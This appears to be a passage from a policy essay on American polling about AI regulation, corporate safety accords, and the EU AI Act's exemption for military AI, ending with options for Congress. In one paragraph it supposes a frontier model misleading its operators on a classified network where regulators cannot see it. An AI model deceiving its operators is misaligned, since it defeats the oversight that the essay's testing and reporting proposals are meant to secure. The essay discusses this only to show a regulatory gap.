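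AI was still less partisan than most subjects. A survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, and the gap between the parties on AI regulation was 65 points, which is still large but smaller than the 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. So the idea that Anthropic's fame might harm general rules is so far a prediction. It could come true if Trump campaigned against a bill that the company supported.

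### Do rivals and company promises weaken the case for law?

Reminders of foreign rivals raise support for autonomous weapons, and opponents of regulation make a similar argument about commercial AI. They say Chinese companies will overtake American ones if the American companies must wait for tests. The public finds this argument much less persuasive. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it fast to stay ahead of countries like China, about eight in ten chose caution.

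Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project is more informative because it covered both subjects. More than half of respondents would develop autonomous weapons if other countries did so first. Yet 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and only 9% preferred speed, although 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Perhaps they see safety rules as part of building better AI, or they may worry about falling behind only when thinking about war.

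That distinction suggests how rivalry could still weaken general rules. Legislators could pass popular tests for commercial models but exempt anything the Pentagon buys, arguing that China will not wait. The public might accept this, because the exemption would cover the uses for which reminders of rivals have the greatest effect. None of the polls discussed here asked about such an exemption.

Company promises might also reduce the pressure for a law. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and Congress had still passed no limit on Project Maven when the company withdrew that promise in 2025. The lack of a law had other causes, so this does not prove that the promise reduced the pressure for one.

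In 2026 the public does not appear satisfied with such promises. Nearly three in four Americans thought technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). That was a week before the accord, so it doesn't show what people think of the new commitments, but the Reuters/Ipsos poll came immediately afterwards and found that most voters still wanted stricter rules. People can want those rules and also support Anthropic's right to set limits, because they may prefer a company's refusal to no limits at all while they wait for Congress.

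The risk is greater among officials. When asked why there is no statute, the White House can point to auditors and board committees. At the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine. If the accord restores some of that confidence, Congress will feel less pressure to legislate, whether or not the audits find anything. The accord's commitments also concern how companies control their own models. They do not limit what a government customer may do with those models, so they leave open the question that started the dispute.

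### What the European exemption leaves uncovered

The European Union has passed the kind of general AI law that Congress has not, partly by leaving out military AI. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor operates them. The main reasons given in the Act are that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that lawmakers considered international law a better framework for regulating weapons.

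The word "exclusively" matters for frontier models because their makers sell them to both civilian and military buyers. If a company offers the same model to a hospital in Lyon and to the French defence ministry, it must document the model because it is on the civilian market. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The ministry benefits from those tests because it is buying the same product.

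But the exemption covers whatever the ministry builds with the model solely for military use. If it combines the model with satellite images to recommend targets, the Act's requirements on record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight do not apply. The Act would usually cover the same software if the police used it, because law enforcement is not exempt, but not if an intelligence service used it for national security. The exemption depends on the purpose of the use, and a government generally knows much more than outsiders about its own purposes.

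A version of the model trained specially for the ministry is harder to classify. The exemption names AI "systems", while the duties on frontier companies apply to AI "models", and elsewhere the Act names both when a provision covers both. The company might argue that a version it never offered to the public is not on the market in the ordinary sense. But this version most needs a separate test, because the company may have removed some of the refusals that made the public version safe.

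If the model misled its operators on a classified network, European regulators might also never find out. The company might be unable to see it, as Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and the ministry would have no duty under the Act to report it to them. The hospital in Lyon would keep using the model, even though its most worrying behaviour had occurred on a network the regulator could not inspect. An exemption meant to keep civilian regulators out of military affairs can therefore leave civilians less safe.

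American law already has a smaller gap of the same kind. California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a company does not have to assess that activity as a danger. This wording resembles the Pentagon's "any lawful use" and has the same weakness.

Europe's experience is some evidence that general AI rules do not depend on distrust of military AI, and that leaving military uses out may make a law easier to pass. Civil-liberties groups campaigned against the EU's exemption for military AI and lost. European governments would have resisted giving Brussels a say over their armed forces, and a bill that covered military AI might have failed. But the exemption leaves open who will check military uses, and distrust of military AI might help here, since sceptical voters give legislators a reason to ask.

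Congress could exempt less than Europe did. It could require companies to test every frontier model, including versions made for the Pentagon, and share classified results only with cleared officials and the intelligence and armed services committees. Rules on how officers may use the models would stay in the defence bill. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. The sponsors of any new standard would have to decide whether it covers models made for the Pentagon. If they copied the European wording, the standard would leave out much of what Americans distrust most.
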